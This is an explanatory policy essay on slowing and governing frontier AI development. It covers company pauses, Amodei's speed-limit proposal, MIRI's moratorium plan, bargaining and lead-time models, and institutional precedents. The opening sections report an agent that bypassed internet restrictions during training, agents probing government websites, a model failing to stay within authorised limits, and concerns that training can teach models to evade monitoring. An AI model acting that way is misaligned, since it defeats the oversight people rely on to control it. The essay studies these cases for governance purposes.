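The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. A published trigger would have left less doubt about which event caused the pause. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, a condition that only OpenAI could judge.

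Later that month OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In this case a test result did trigger the action, before the model's public release. Once again OpenAI ran the test, made the decision and would choose when to reverse it. Shelving a release also doesn't prevent a company from using the model internally.

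OpenAI and Anthropic were both still releasing leading models as of 30 November and said they meant to slow down rather than stop, according to the Bulgarian outlet Actualno in *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Anthropic released two models in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

At the end of November Anthropic announced that it had put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, in order to improve security and alignment. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile account of the announcement, reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It slowed down voluntarily, having dropped its pledge in February, but nobody can count on a company to be cautious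 without a binding commitment.

The US government also imposed mandatory delays based on AI capabilities. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then decided that GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay its full release and divide it into restricted tiers.

### The case for slowing down together

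Many people inside the companies think voluntary pauses are not enough. In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They wanted people to have the means of slowing automated AI research before they needed them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities* stresses that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

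They reason that no company or country can slow the field by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race, and receive the following invented payoffs, with company A's listed first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
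| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing therefore gives A one extra point whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed.

A penalty can change this. If inspectors catch a company that breaks the agreement with probability *q*, and the penalty is *F* points, each company does better by slowing when

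*qF* > 1

Inspectors must catch more than half of all violations if the penalty is 2 points, but only a little more than one in ten if it is 10. Weak monitoring can therefore be enough if the authority can impose a large penalty, but no penalty deters violations if the chance of detection is zero.

The table makes the situation look starker than it is. Companies make these choices repeatedly, and Anthropic has shown that one of them can withstand a six-week delay, though a year-long delay would be much harder. Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh (2026) notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the news, but one day's trading is weak evidence.

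### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. He changed his mind because AI systems had begun to speed up AI research and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of misaligned agents might do.

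His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. They check whether it follows its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
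- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

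METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol shows why this might help. METR concluded that tests of a finished model cannot show whether training has merely taught it to evade monitoring, and that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out. Its confidentiality agreement also gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on private information. METR changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warned readers not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight.

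Embedding evaluators in companies hasn't fully solved the problem of access. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are doing useful things but not giving evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property. Even with full access, an evaluator could only report that a company had broken a commitment, and somebody else would have to stop the company.

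Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, which makes it legally difficult for companies to coordinate. Amodei acknowledges that some useful coordination would need government support. In November he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further, and a "speed limit" on AI that builds AI.

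### How the speed limit would work

The speed limit is a waiting period before a new model can be used for research on future models. Anthropic already requires a 14-day wait for newly trained models that advance the frontier, with an exception for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. People would study each model during that time, before using it to help build the next one.

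If each model helps to build its successor, building a model takes *T* days, and the wait lasts *w* days, then developers can produce at most 365 / (*T* + *w*) models in a year. The wait therefore matters more when *T* is short compared with *w*.

| Days to build the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
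| 5 | 73.0 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

While development takes months, a 14-day wait between models makes little difference. If AI cut development to five days, the same wait would reduce the number of models from 73 a year to about 19, and a 90-day wait would reduce it to fewer than four. However fast research became, a 90-day wait would cap the chain at about four models a year. The rule is attractive as an intermediate policy because it would barely slow development until it was needed and would constrain it most during an intelligence explosion.

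The trigger is also easier to observe than a time horizon. Someone still has to decide whether a model "advances the frontier", but an embedded evaluator could record when a training run ends. The weakness is that the wait expires after a fixed time unless an agency extends it, even if researchers have learned nothing reassuring. The wait also limits how often models improve but not how much each one improves, and older models could continue doing research during it.

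Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, objects that the plan relies entirely on the regulator. He argues that Amodei explains how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would have the power to shut it down, and that leading companies that can afford many lawyers would shape the rules to exclude others. This is a serious concern about an agency that could extend a wait indefinitely. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons and allowing appeals would reduce the risk without leaving the decision to the companies.

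Other critics think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough to Stop Danger of Superintelligence* reports that Representative Casar wants to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control, as his bill with Senator Sanders would do. Earlier in the year, Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, made a related objection to Amodei's proposals, arguing that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not only its deployment. Elon Musk supports pacing, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Limiting deployment in this way would not slow an intelligence explosion inside a company.

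### A pause that leads to a moratorium

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, wants to go much further. Its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that developers are on course to build superintelligence without knowing how to control it, and that this would likely cause human extinction. It proposes that governments first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. This would include ways to monitor computing power, secure existing models and respond to emergencies.

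Governments would then use it to impose a "Halt". The plan starts with a short-term pause, during which governments would prepare for a long-term moratorium. The moratorium would end when the field had justified confidence that it could resume without risking catastrophe, which might take decades of research.

Barnett and Scher compare this with three other paths. In a US national project, the government races to develop advanced AI and control it worldwide. Under a light-touch approach, companies continue much as they did in 2025. In the third, countries hold back one another's projects by threatening to sabotage them.

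| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements and favour the path they recommend. The low risk of war depends on the major powers agreeing to the Halt. If China or the United States refused, enforcing it could lead to the conflict the plan is meant to avoid. Barnett and Scher admit that their preferred path is hard to implement, would delay AI's benefits and isn't a complete strategy.

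The Off Switch is easier to defend than the Halt because even someone who expects AI to go well may want governments to be able to stop it in an emergency. Similarly, the employees who signed the July letter wanted the means to slow research but did not yet ask for a slowdown. The Off Switch would need much of the same equipment as chip inspections, and a government could support building it without deciding whether to use it.

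The condition for ending the Halt is a weak point. "Justified confidence" isn't measurable, and the experts who now disagree about whether alignment is solvable would probably disagree about whether someone had solved it. If nobody had the authority to settle the question, the Halt might last indefinitely, or collapse when one country lost patience. Governments would need to give someone that authority before the Halt began, when none of them yet knew whose interests the decision would favour.

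### Does governing AGI concede that people should build it?

Some people who want to stop AGI object to nearly every proposal described so far. In their view, governments that discuss who should own an AGI company, or how long it should wait between generations of models, seem to have accepted that somebody will build AGI. A LessWrong reader made this objection to Bostrom, arguing that "the only safe AGI is no AGI" and that people should unite in calling for a shutdown.

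Bostrom replies that his paper doesn't address whether developing AGI is desirable. That is a fair description of the paper, but it doesn't answer the worry that detailed plans for building AGI make a ban seem less realistic.

He also defended going ahead, on the ground that people alive now would probably live longer with AGI than without it. Suppose someone can expect 40 more years without AGI. With AGI in five years, they live for another 1,000 years if it is aligned and die immediately if it isn't. If *p* is the chance that it is aligned, AGI gives them a longer expected life when

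1,000*p* + 5(1 − *p*) > 40

which is true for any *p* above about 3.5 percent. The figures of 40 and 1,000 are invented, but they show why Bostrom thinks even a quite small chance of alignment could be enough. He adds that unaligned AGI is far from certain to kill everyone.

The reader would refuse the gamble even at odds of 99 to 1 in its favour. A person who dies early loses some decades, but extinction also ends every future generation. Nobody has asked the rest of humanity whether they accept the risk. The reader also thought governance was more tractable than alignment, because campaigns for regulation had produced results while nobody had shown that alignment was possible even in principle.

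Bostrom calculates what would benefit a selfish person alive today. Like his later work on timing, the calculation leaves out future people, and it doesn't give anyone the right to take the risk on others' behalf. The reader has the stronger argument on those points, but they don't show that governing AGI is a mistake. A ban would still need an observer, an authority and a way to find secret projects, all of which would also be useful if the ban failed.

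The objection is strongest against arrangements that allow development unless someone proves it dangerous. MIRI's Halt reverses that default, but Barnett and Scher hope that a more mature field will eventually build advanced AI under it. So even a moratorium can govern the path to AGI, if its supporters state what would end it.

Amodei gives three reasons for calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable": authoritarian states might build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it is possible to build it safely. Only the first depends on who else pauses. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. His answer would show whether the dispute is mostly about enforcement or whether he would oppose a pause even with better inspections.

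### The argument that pauses help rivals

The US administration rejects a general slowdown because it sees AI as a contest between nations. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On this view, an American pause would give China time to catch up, and China might break any agreement to pause together. If the new Congress passes a law based on Amodei's principles, Trump can veto it.

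Beijing distrusts the idea for the opposite reason. Global Times, a Chinese state outlet, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology. The suspicion has some basis, because Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that hold back China's AI industry. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should slow down while it is behind.

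The argument about rivals is strongest against a long pause by one country. Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. His company's six-week delay would use up about 12 to 23 percent of that lead. If all American developers stopped for the extra year or two that he hopes to gain, they would lose all of it, unless export controls widened the gap or China slowed down too.

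This objection is weaker against a commitment that depends on what the rival does. The United States could promise to limit its largest training runs only while inspectors confirmed that China was doing the same. This would protect the American position as long as inspectors detected cheating soon enough. Neither government has offered such terms, and an administration that expected to win the race might refuse them even with perfect inspection.

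Trump's slogan also assumes that the country that wins the race controls what it has built. If the first superintelligence were misaligned, both countries would lose, however large the American lead. The administration already accepts a version of this point in particular cases, since in 2026 its officials held back American models whose capabilities they judged too dangerous to release freely.

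## Whether to build institutions early or wait

In 2026 American officials could hold back AI models quickly because they already had export controls, which legislators had created long before anyone built a frontier model. Stix (2021) observes in *Foundations for the future* that governments often respond to unexpected change with existing institutions and legal texts because this can be quicker than developing something new. She adds that new institutions are hard to change, and that deciding not to create one can also have lasting effects. A government that waits will therefore face the next crisis with the institutions it already has, most of which it created for other purposes.

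### The case for building early

The argument for starting now has four premises:

1. Institutions have long lead times. (Lead time is the time from the decision to create an institution until it can do its job.)
2. Warning of the need for them may be short.
3. Rivals can strike a bargain more easily before anyone knows who will win.
4. People can't leave some of the choices to future AI advisers.

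Whether to build institutions early depends mostly on how long they take to build and how much warning governments get. With twenty years' notice, a government could build almost any institution. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 Forethought paper by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that an intelligence explosion would force people to settle major questions much faster than their institutions normally can, with little time for trial and error. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century and could quite possibly start in the next ten years.

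They also expect the warning to be ambiguous. If each advance in AI is modest, people may never all agree that something serious has begun. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which people who wait for certainty get it too late to prepare, and compare waiting to buying home insurance after seeing smoke under the kitchen door.

Preparing early makes sense as insurance when it costs little. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that much preparation would waste little if it proved unnecessary, which is true of training officials or drafting a treaty. But a single international AGI project would cost an enormous amount and shut down its competitors.

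### How long institutions take

Supporters of an international AI agency most often cite nuclear inspection as a precedent, and it took years to establish. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. According to the IAEA (2016), 81 nations approved its statute in October 1956. The IAEA's *History* dates the agency's official founding to 29 July 1957, when the United States ratified the statute and it took effect. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, the agency first applied safeguards in 1959, to a Japanese research reactor, and carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a small reactor in Norway.

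The delay is even longer if counted from the first public proposal for nuclear safeguards. In *Nuclear Safeguards* (2007), David Fischer, a former IAEA official, traces that proposal to a joint American, British and Canadian declaration in November 1945, more than sixteen years before the first inspection.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Legislators adopted it in 2024, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers in August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems will not apply to recruitment and credit scoring until more than six and a half years after the proposal, and to medical devices until more than seven years after.

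The UK moved much faster. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the country's AI institute in October 2023, and the institute published its first model evaluations in May 2024. It had a head start because it grew out of a taskforce that the government had announced in April 2023.

| Institution | Proposed or announced | Legal basis | First work | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | December 1953 | In force July 1957 | First inspection, 1962 | More than 8 years |
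| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | Adopted 2024 | First formal requests, August 2026 | 5 years 4 months |
| UK AI institute | October 2023 | None | First published evaluations, May 2024 | 7 months |

Three cases can't establish a rule, but the differences in speed make sense. The British government could hire testers without anyone's permission, though it needed developers to cooperate. The AI Act needed a majority in the European Parliament and among the member states, and the IAEA needed the support of both superpowers. The UK also saved time by giving its institute no legal powers, so the institute has depended on developers' goodwill.

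The times in the table are counted from a proposal, so they include years of bargaining before any decision. Counted from the decision, a formal request under the AI Act took just over two years, and an IAEA inspection took more than five. The table's longer figures apply to a government that plans to wait for a warning, unless the parties have already done their bargaining.

### Bargaining before anyone has won

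The United States and China could each promise now to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins the race to superintelligence. Once one country has won, it no longer has a reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse think both countries could accept such a deal beforehand, because a country should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having all of them.

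They make a similar point about politics within a country. Nearly every American would probably agree today that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. People who begin to see that they could belong to such a group will be less keen on restrictions.

The room for a deal depends on how likely each side thinks it is to win. Suppose each country values a share *s* of the total at √*s*, so that a quarter of everything is worth half as much as all of it. A country with a probability *p* of winning everything will then accept any guaranteed share of at least *p*². If both sides agree that the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning and China 20 percent, the United States will accept as little as 64 percent and China as little as 4 percent, which leaves 32 percent to bargain over. But if each side believes it has an 80 percent chance, each will insist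 on at least 64 percent, and no division can satisfy both.

Uncertainty about who will win therefore encourages bargaining only if the rivals recognize it. An administration confident of winning may see little reason to bargain even now.

Signing early also doesn't remove the winner's temptation to break the deal, as Britain learned from the McMahon Act. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such commitments credible is very challenging, though they hope AI could help. The bargaining argument is therefore a stronger case for early arrangements that give each side something it can keep, such as data centres on its own territory, than for early promises.

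Some bargaining power is also temporary. Machine learning researchers could refuse as a group to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect them to lose most of this influence once AI has automated their work.

### Leaving decisions to AI advisers

Someone could accept all of this and still think that building institutions early is wasted effort. They might argue that a misaligned superintelligence will take over and make any governance plans irrelevant, while an aligned one can design better institutions than people could. On this view, people should work on alignment now and leave almost everything else until later.

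MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with this in some cases. They see limited value in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it far better, and little point in most early work on governing nanotechnology. But they argue that some problems will arise before the advisers are available. The leaders of a country or an AI company could use AI of intermediate ability to seize power, and they would then control any later superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger comes earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because AI systems can take over more easily when they are helping willing people who already have a good deal of power.

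Some choices also become hard to revisit. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many drones they build later. The last significant international agreement on outer space has stood effectively unchanged for nearly sixty years. Superintelligence might quickly draft a better space treaty, but governments would still have to agree to replace the old one.

People would still learn and make decisions slowly, even with fast advisers. Political terms usually last years, and replacing a chief executive can take months or longer, so whoever holds office when an intelligence explosion starts may well hold it throughout. Leaders who have never thought about the subject would have to learn it during the crisis.

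Officials might not be able to use advice from AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that British and American civil servants working on sensitive subjects couldn't easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, described the same problem to Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said some agencies had money left over from cutting staff but couldn't spend it on AI, which came out of a separate technology budget. He also said young officials often used AI through their personal accounts, partly because freedom of information laws could make their questions public.

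The advice AI gives will also depend on earlier choices. A model can flatter a politician or urge her to reconsider, and it can help her with a plan to stay in power or refuse to. Developers already make these choices in model specifications, which set out how a model should behave. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask, for instance, what an AI system should do if the president gives it an order that may conflict with the Constitution, and how sure it must be before it refuses. People can't leave that question to the system, because its own behaviour is what is in dispute.

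This argument is strong for decisions about who holds power and who gets to use the advisers, but much weaker for technical standards, because a later government with better advice can rewrite testing rules that turn out badly if it still has the authority and wants to.

### Collingridge's dilemma

One argument for waiting is that early rules are based on poor information. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can't know enough about a young technology's harms to justify controlling it, but that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". This problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, is also a reason to act early, because control gets harder with time.

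Collingridge's answer was to make decisions that people can reverse. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists his recommendations, which include keeping several options open, choosing low fixed costs when nobody knows what a mistake would cost to fix, and avoiding decisions that can't be taken in small steps. He thought long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure were signs that a technology would be hard to correct. His examples included nuclear power and the American space shuttle.

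Collingridge was writing about technologies, but the same signs apply to institutions. MacAskill's proposed AGI project has all of them, while a chip registry that relies on reports from six companies has hardly any. This complicates the argument from lead times, because if an institution takes eight years to create, governments have to start early to have it in time, but its mistakes are also likely to be hard to correct.

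The IAEA's founders got its purpose wrong. Fischer's *Looking back*, written for the agency's thirtieth anniversary, recalls that Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind, and that none looked achievable soon when the agency began work in 1957. The main one was to reverse the nuclear arms race by reducing American and Soviet stocks of bomb material until neither side could deliver a knock-out blow. The agency instead became important for inspecting states that had given up nuclear weapons. Its early design was poor, but governments already had an organisation with staff and legal standing when they found a different use for it.

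Stix describes the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act as a framework for high-risk systems. Legislators added the duties for general-purpose models, which the AI Office now enforces, during the negotiations. Because the drafters started early, they too missed an important development, but legislators already had a bill to amend when better models appeared.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, concludes from past cases that the dilemma is real but much less disabling than its starkest version suggests. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the roads, for example, and cleaned up their exhaust afterwards. Regulation caught up because scientists understood the pollutants and most of the damage was neither sudden nor irreversible. This is good evidence for waiting when harm builds up slowly, but poor evidence about an intelligence explosion.

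Early control has sometimes worked despite poor knowledge. Nobody could reliably calculate the chance of a nuclear reactor accident, but a small number of competent operators ran the plants, engineers could add several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety in principle. In the 1970s, scientists worried that recombinant DNA experiments might create dangerous organisms, and research stopped while experts assessed the risk. Governments had strong control over this research because it was publicly funded.

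The article names AI among the hard cases because the term covers many capabilities whose risks depend on how people use them. That is true of AI in general, but frontier training resembles nuclear power in that it takes place in a few very large facilities. However, private companies pay for it, and political opposition to strict control is strong. Governments that want to act early should probably start with the data centres and training runs, where they know what to look for, and be slower to regulate uses they can't yet foresee.

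### Dean Ball's case for waiting

Ball shares many of the forecasts that lead others to favour building institutions early. In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in September 2025, he put the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at 80 to 90 percent. He doubted that AI would turn on people on its own, but he took seriously the risks that terrorists would misuse it and that a few companies would become far too powerful. He still opposed most proposals for governing AI because, he said, "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early choices narrow later ones.

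His example was open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. If many people can build powerful systems, no single company can dominate, so a rule that burdened open models might help create the concentration of power he fears. He also admitted that open models might be terrible. He didn't think anyone knew enough about the economics of AI to say, for instance, whether its developers would resemble utilities or Standard Oil.

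Changes in the technology could matter just as much. Ball expected future systems to learn new skills on the job, but he didn't know how they would do it. Developers might let a model take in far more text at once, which wouldn't change the governance much. Or a model might keep updating its internal settings as it worked. In that case, a system that passed its safety tests in March could behave quite differently by June, and a law built around testing before release wouldn't address the problem.

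Ball had two further objections to a new public regulator. The first was that AGI will change how government works, so it makes little sense to extend ageing institutions to cover it. The second was that interest groups would try to take the regulator over. Teachers or therapists who felt threatened by AI might press a body meant to prevent catastrophes to protect their jobs instead. Ball saw laws in Nevada and Illinois that stop chatbots from providing mental health services as a sign of this, though supporters could reply that the laws protect patients.

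Ball did support a good deal of action, however:

- transparency requirements and whistleblower protection, which he thought would help in almost any future;
- specific defences against well-understood threats, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA;
- legal liability for harm, which lets courts respond to problems that nobody predicted;
- rules that apply to companies according to their spending on research and development, in place of thresholds based on computing power;
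- private supervisors for frontier developers, which the government would charter and audit.

He used quantum computing as a comparison for defences. Mathematicians have very good reason to think that quantum computers could break existing encryption, so the American government has set standards for new encryption before the danger arrives. He wanted similar early work on biological and computer security. His model for private supervision was banking, where an official can issue a "matter requiring attention" to warn a bank that a lawful practice could become dangerous. The official then checks on the practice again some months later.

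Ball also changed his position in response to new evidence. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, though only moderately by the end. About a month after the bill's final amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, and Ball concluded that superhuman coding or mathematics was well within sight. In 2025 he supported SB 53, the bill that succeeded SB 1047. He pointed out that in the meantime there had been no catastrophe that SB 1047 would have prevented.

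In that case, waiting a year did little harm. But SB 53 is mainly a transparency law, and California could pass it the year after vetoing its predecessor. Nobody could create an international inspectorate that quickly after a similar surprise.

Wiblin raised the main objection to waiting. A government that adopts rules early can see how they work and revise them, while one that waits for clarity may never get it, because AI will keep changing. But he also said that governments tend to pass rules and then leave them alone. European legislators amended the AI Act within about two years of adopting it, so revision is possible, but much of the amendment postponed duties that nobody was ready to enforce.

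Ball's point about the future of government is weaker than his point about technology. AGI may eventually make better institutions possible, but today's governments will be in charge while it arrives, and they will need some way to deal with it. Ball seems to accept this in practice, since he has worked with Fathom, a non-profit that is designing private supervisors for AI. Those supervisors would also take time to build and could be hard to replace. He disagrees with supporters of early building mainly about whether public officials should gain broad authority before anyone knows what it is for, rather than about whether to prepare.

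### A simple model of the choice

The trade-off between poor information and lost time can be put in a formula. The model below is only illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. It uses six quantities:

- *T*, the time until people need the institution;
- *w*, the warning time, or how long before that moment they learn that they will need it;
- *L*, the institution's lead time;
- *V*, the value of a well-designed institution that is ready when needed;
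- *d*, the value lost because early builders know less and design it worse;
- *c*, the extra cost of building early.

A government that starts today has the institution in time if the need is at least *L* years away. A government that waits until the warning has it in time only if the warning comes at least *L* years ahead, but it gets the better design. Starting early is therefore the better choice when

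*P*(*T* ≥ *L*)(*V* − *d*) − *P*(*w* ≥ *L*)*V* − *c* > 0

Suppose *V* is 100, *d* is 20 and *c* is 5. The table compares institutions with three different lead times.

| Lead time | Chance an early start is in time | Chance that waiting is in time | Value of starting early, after cost | Value of waiting | Gain from starting early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95% | 60% | 71 | 60 | 11 |
| 3 years | 70% | 20% | 51 | 20 | 31 |
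| 8 years | 30% | 5% | 19 | 5 | 14 |

An early start helps the three-year institution most because it raises the chance that the institution will exist in time by 50 percentage points, from 20 percent to 70 percent. Waiting often works for a one-year institution, so an early start adds only 35 points. An eight-year institution will probably be too late even if work begins today, so an early start adds only 25 points.

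An early start benefits the one-year institution slightly less than the eight-year one, even though it adds more to the one-year institution's chance of being ready. This is because a one-year institution built early would almost always be used, so its design flaws would almost always do harm, with an average loss of 19 (0.95 × 20). The average loss for the eight-year institution is only 6, because it would usually arrive too late for its design to matter.

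For the three-year institution, waiting is better once *d* exceeds about 64, meaning that the early design loses nearly two-thirds of the value. For the one-year institution, the threshold is about 32. Poor information is therefore a much better reason to delay an institution that a government can build quickly than one that takes longer. If the early institution would do more harm than good, which is roughly Ball's fear about a captured regulator, *d* is greater than 100 and waiting is better at every lead time.

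### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that a government starts work as soon as it gets a warning. If governments act on only half of the warnings that come early enough, the gains from starting early rise to 41, 41 and 16.5 for lead times of one, three and eight years, respectively. The gain rises most for the institution with a one-year lead time, because the case for waiting to build it depended on a prompt response.

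The model also leaves out a reason to wait. In the model, an institution that turns out to be unnecessary costs only *c*, but a bad regulator could do damage every year, and an arrangement that is hard to change might block a better one. The model also treats the date when an institution is needed and the length of the warning as fixed. A testing body might lengthen the warning by spotting dangerous capabilities sooner, while an international AGI project might bring the date forward by speeding up AI. Politics is missing too. Governments may refuse to create an inspectorate until an accident frightens them, and rivals who would have bargained early may refuse later.

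The biggest simplification is the assumption that a government must build the whole institution now or none of it. Suppose that hiring, building secure facilities and negotiating take two of the three years, and adopting detailed rules takes the last. A government could start the first two years' work today and leave the rules until a warning arrives, when it would know enough to avoid the early design loss. This is close to the approach Winter and Bullock recommend, which they call radical optionality.

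The plan works if the need is at least three years away and the warning is at least one year long. The chance of a warning that long is 60 percent, but some of those warnings could come in cases where the need arises between one and three years from now, too soon for the plan to work. Those cases have a 25 percent chance (95 minus 70), so the plan's chance of success is between 35 and 60 percent. With the same extra cost of 5, it gains between 10 and 35 over waiting, compared with 31 for building everything now. If the early design were worse, with *d* at 40, building everything now would gain only 17, and preparing in advance would compare more favorably.

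MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest something similar for outer space. Governments could agree now on limits to claiming resources there that would take effect only once an intelligence explosion had begun or the space economy had reached 1 percent of the size of Earth's. This would give governments the advantage of bargaining early without restricting anyone yet.

Both plans depend on how quickly governments can take the last step, adopting the rules. California took about a year to pass a new law after its governor vetoed SB 1047. The European Union took about three years to adopt the AI Act after the Commission proposed it. If adoption takes three years rather than one, even a government that has already hired all its experts will need three years' warning, so it should start on the legislation now.

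## How temporary arrangements end, persist or break down

A legislature that starts early will often adopt rules it expects to replace within a few years. An intermediate arrangement may end in a handover, in which a lasting arrangement replaces it. The members of Intelsat agreed on a successor to their interim arrangement, though three years late. An arrangement can also persist because nobody replaces it, or collapse because a strong party leaves. Atomic cooperation between Britain and the United States collapsed in this way after the McMahon Act.

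### A provisional agreement that lasted 47 years

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) governed much of world trade from 1948 until the World Trade Organization (WTO) began in 1995, and remained provisional throughout. After the Second World War, governments wanted an International Trade Organization (ITO) with rules on employment, investment and business practices as well as trade. Its charter took a long time to negotiate, so a smaller group of countries worked separately on tariffs, the taxes on imports. According to the WTO's *The GATT years*, by October 1947 the group had grown from 15 countries to 23 and agreed on 45,000 tariff concessions affecting about a fifth of world trade.

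The governments that negotiated GATT wanted its concessions to take effect quickly. Under the protocol reproduced in the WTO's *Provisional Application of the General Agreement*, they applied a large part of GATT only as far as their existing laws allowed, and any of them could leave on sixty days' notice. GATT also provided that the rules in the International Trade Organization's charter would replace the corresponding GATT rules on the day the charter took effect.

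The charter of the International Trade Organization (ITO) never took effect. The US Congress never voted on it, and in 1950 the American government announced it would not seek ratification. Years later, the United Nations document *The International Trade Organization and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* still listed the ITO as "Not yet established".

In the 1950s, members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) planned an Organization for Trade Cooperation to administer it, but they couldn't get the United States, an indispensable member, to join. McRae's (2021) claim in *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* that nobody tried to make GATT permanent until the WTO negotiations overlooks this plan. A journal report, *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (1957), records that the outgoing chairman, Dana Wilgress, warned delegates in 1956 that other machinery would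 probably replace GATT if it did not become more permanent. The members discussed the question again in 1965, 1977 and 1990.

The weak commitments that made GATT look temporary also helped it last. President Truman approved it under powers he already had and never submitted it to Congress, as Time's *The Fight Over GATT* reported. Aaronson, in *From GATT to WTO*, explains that the exemption for existing laws let the United States promote freer trade while breaking GATT's rules when it needed to. *Origins of the GATT* attributes GATT's endurance more to a practical and inclusive procedure than to belief in free trade. Each of the eight negotiating rounds also gave members more to lose by leaving. GATT had 128 members by the end, and only four governments had ever withdrawn, all by 1953.

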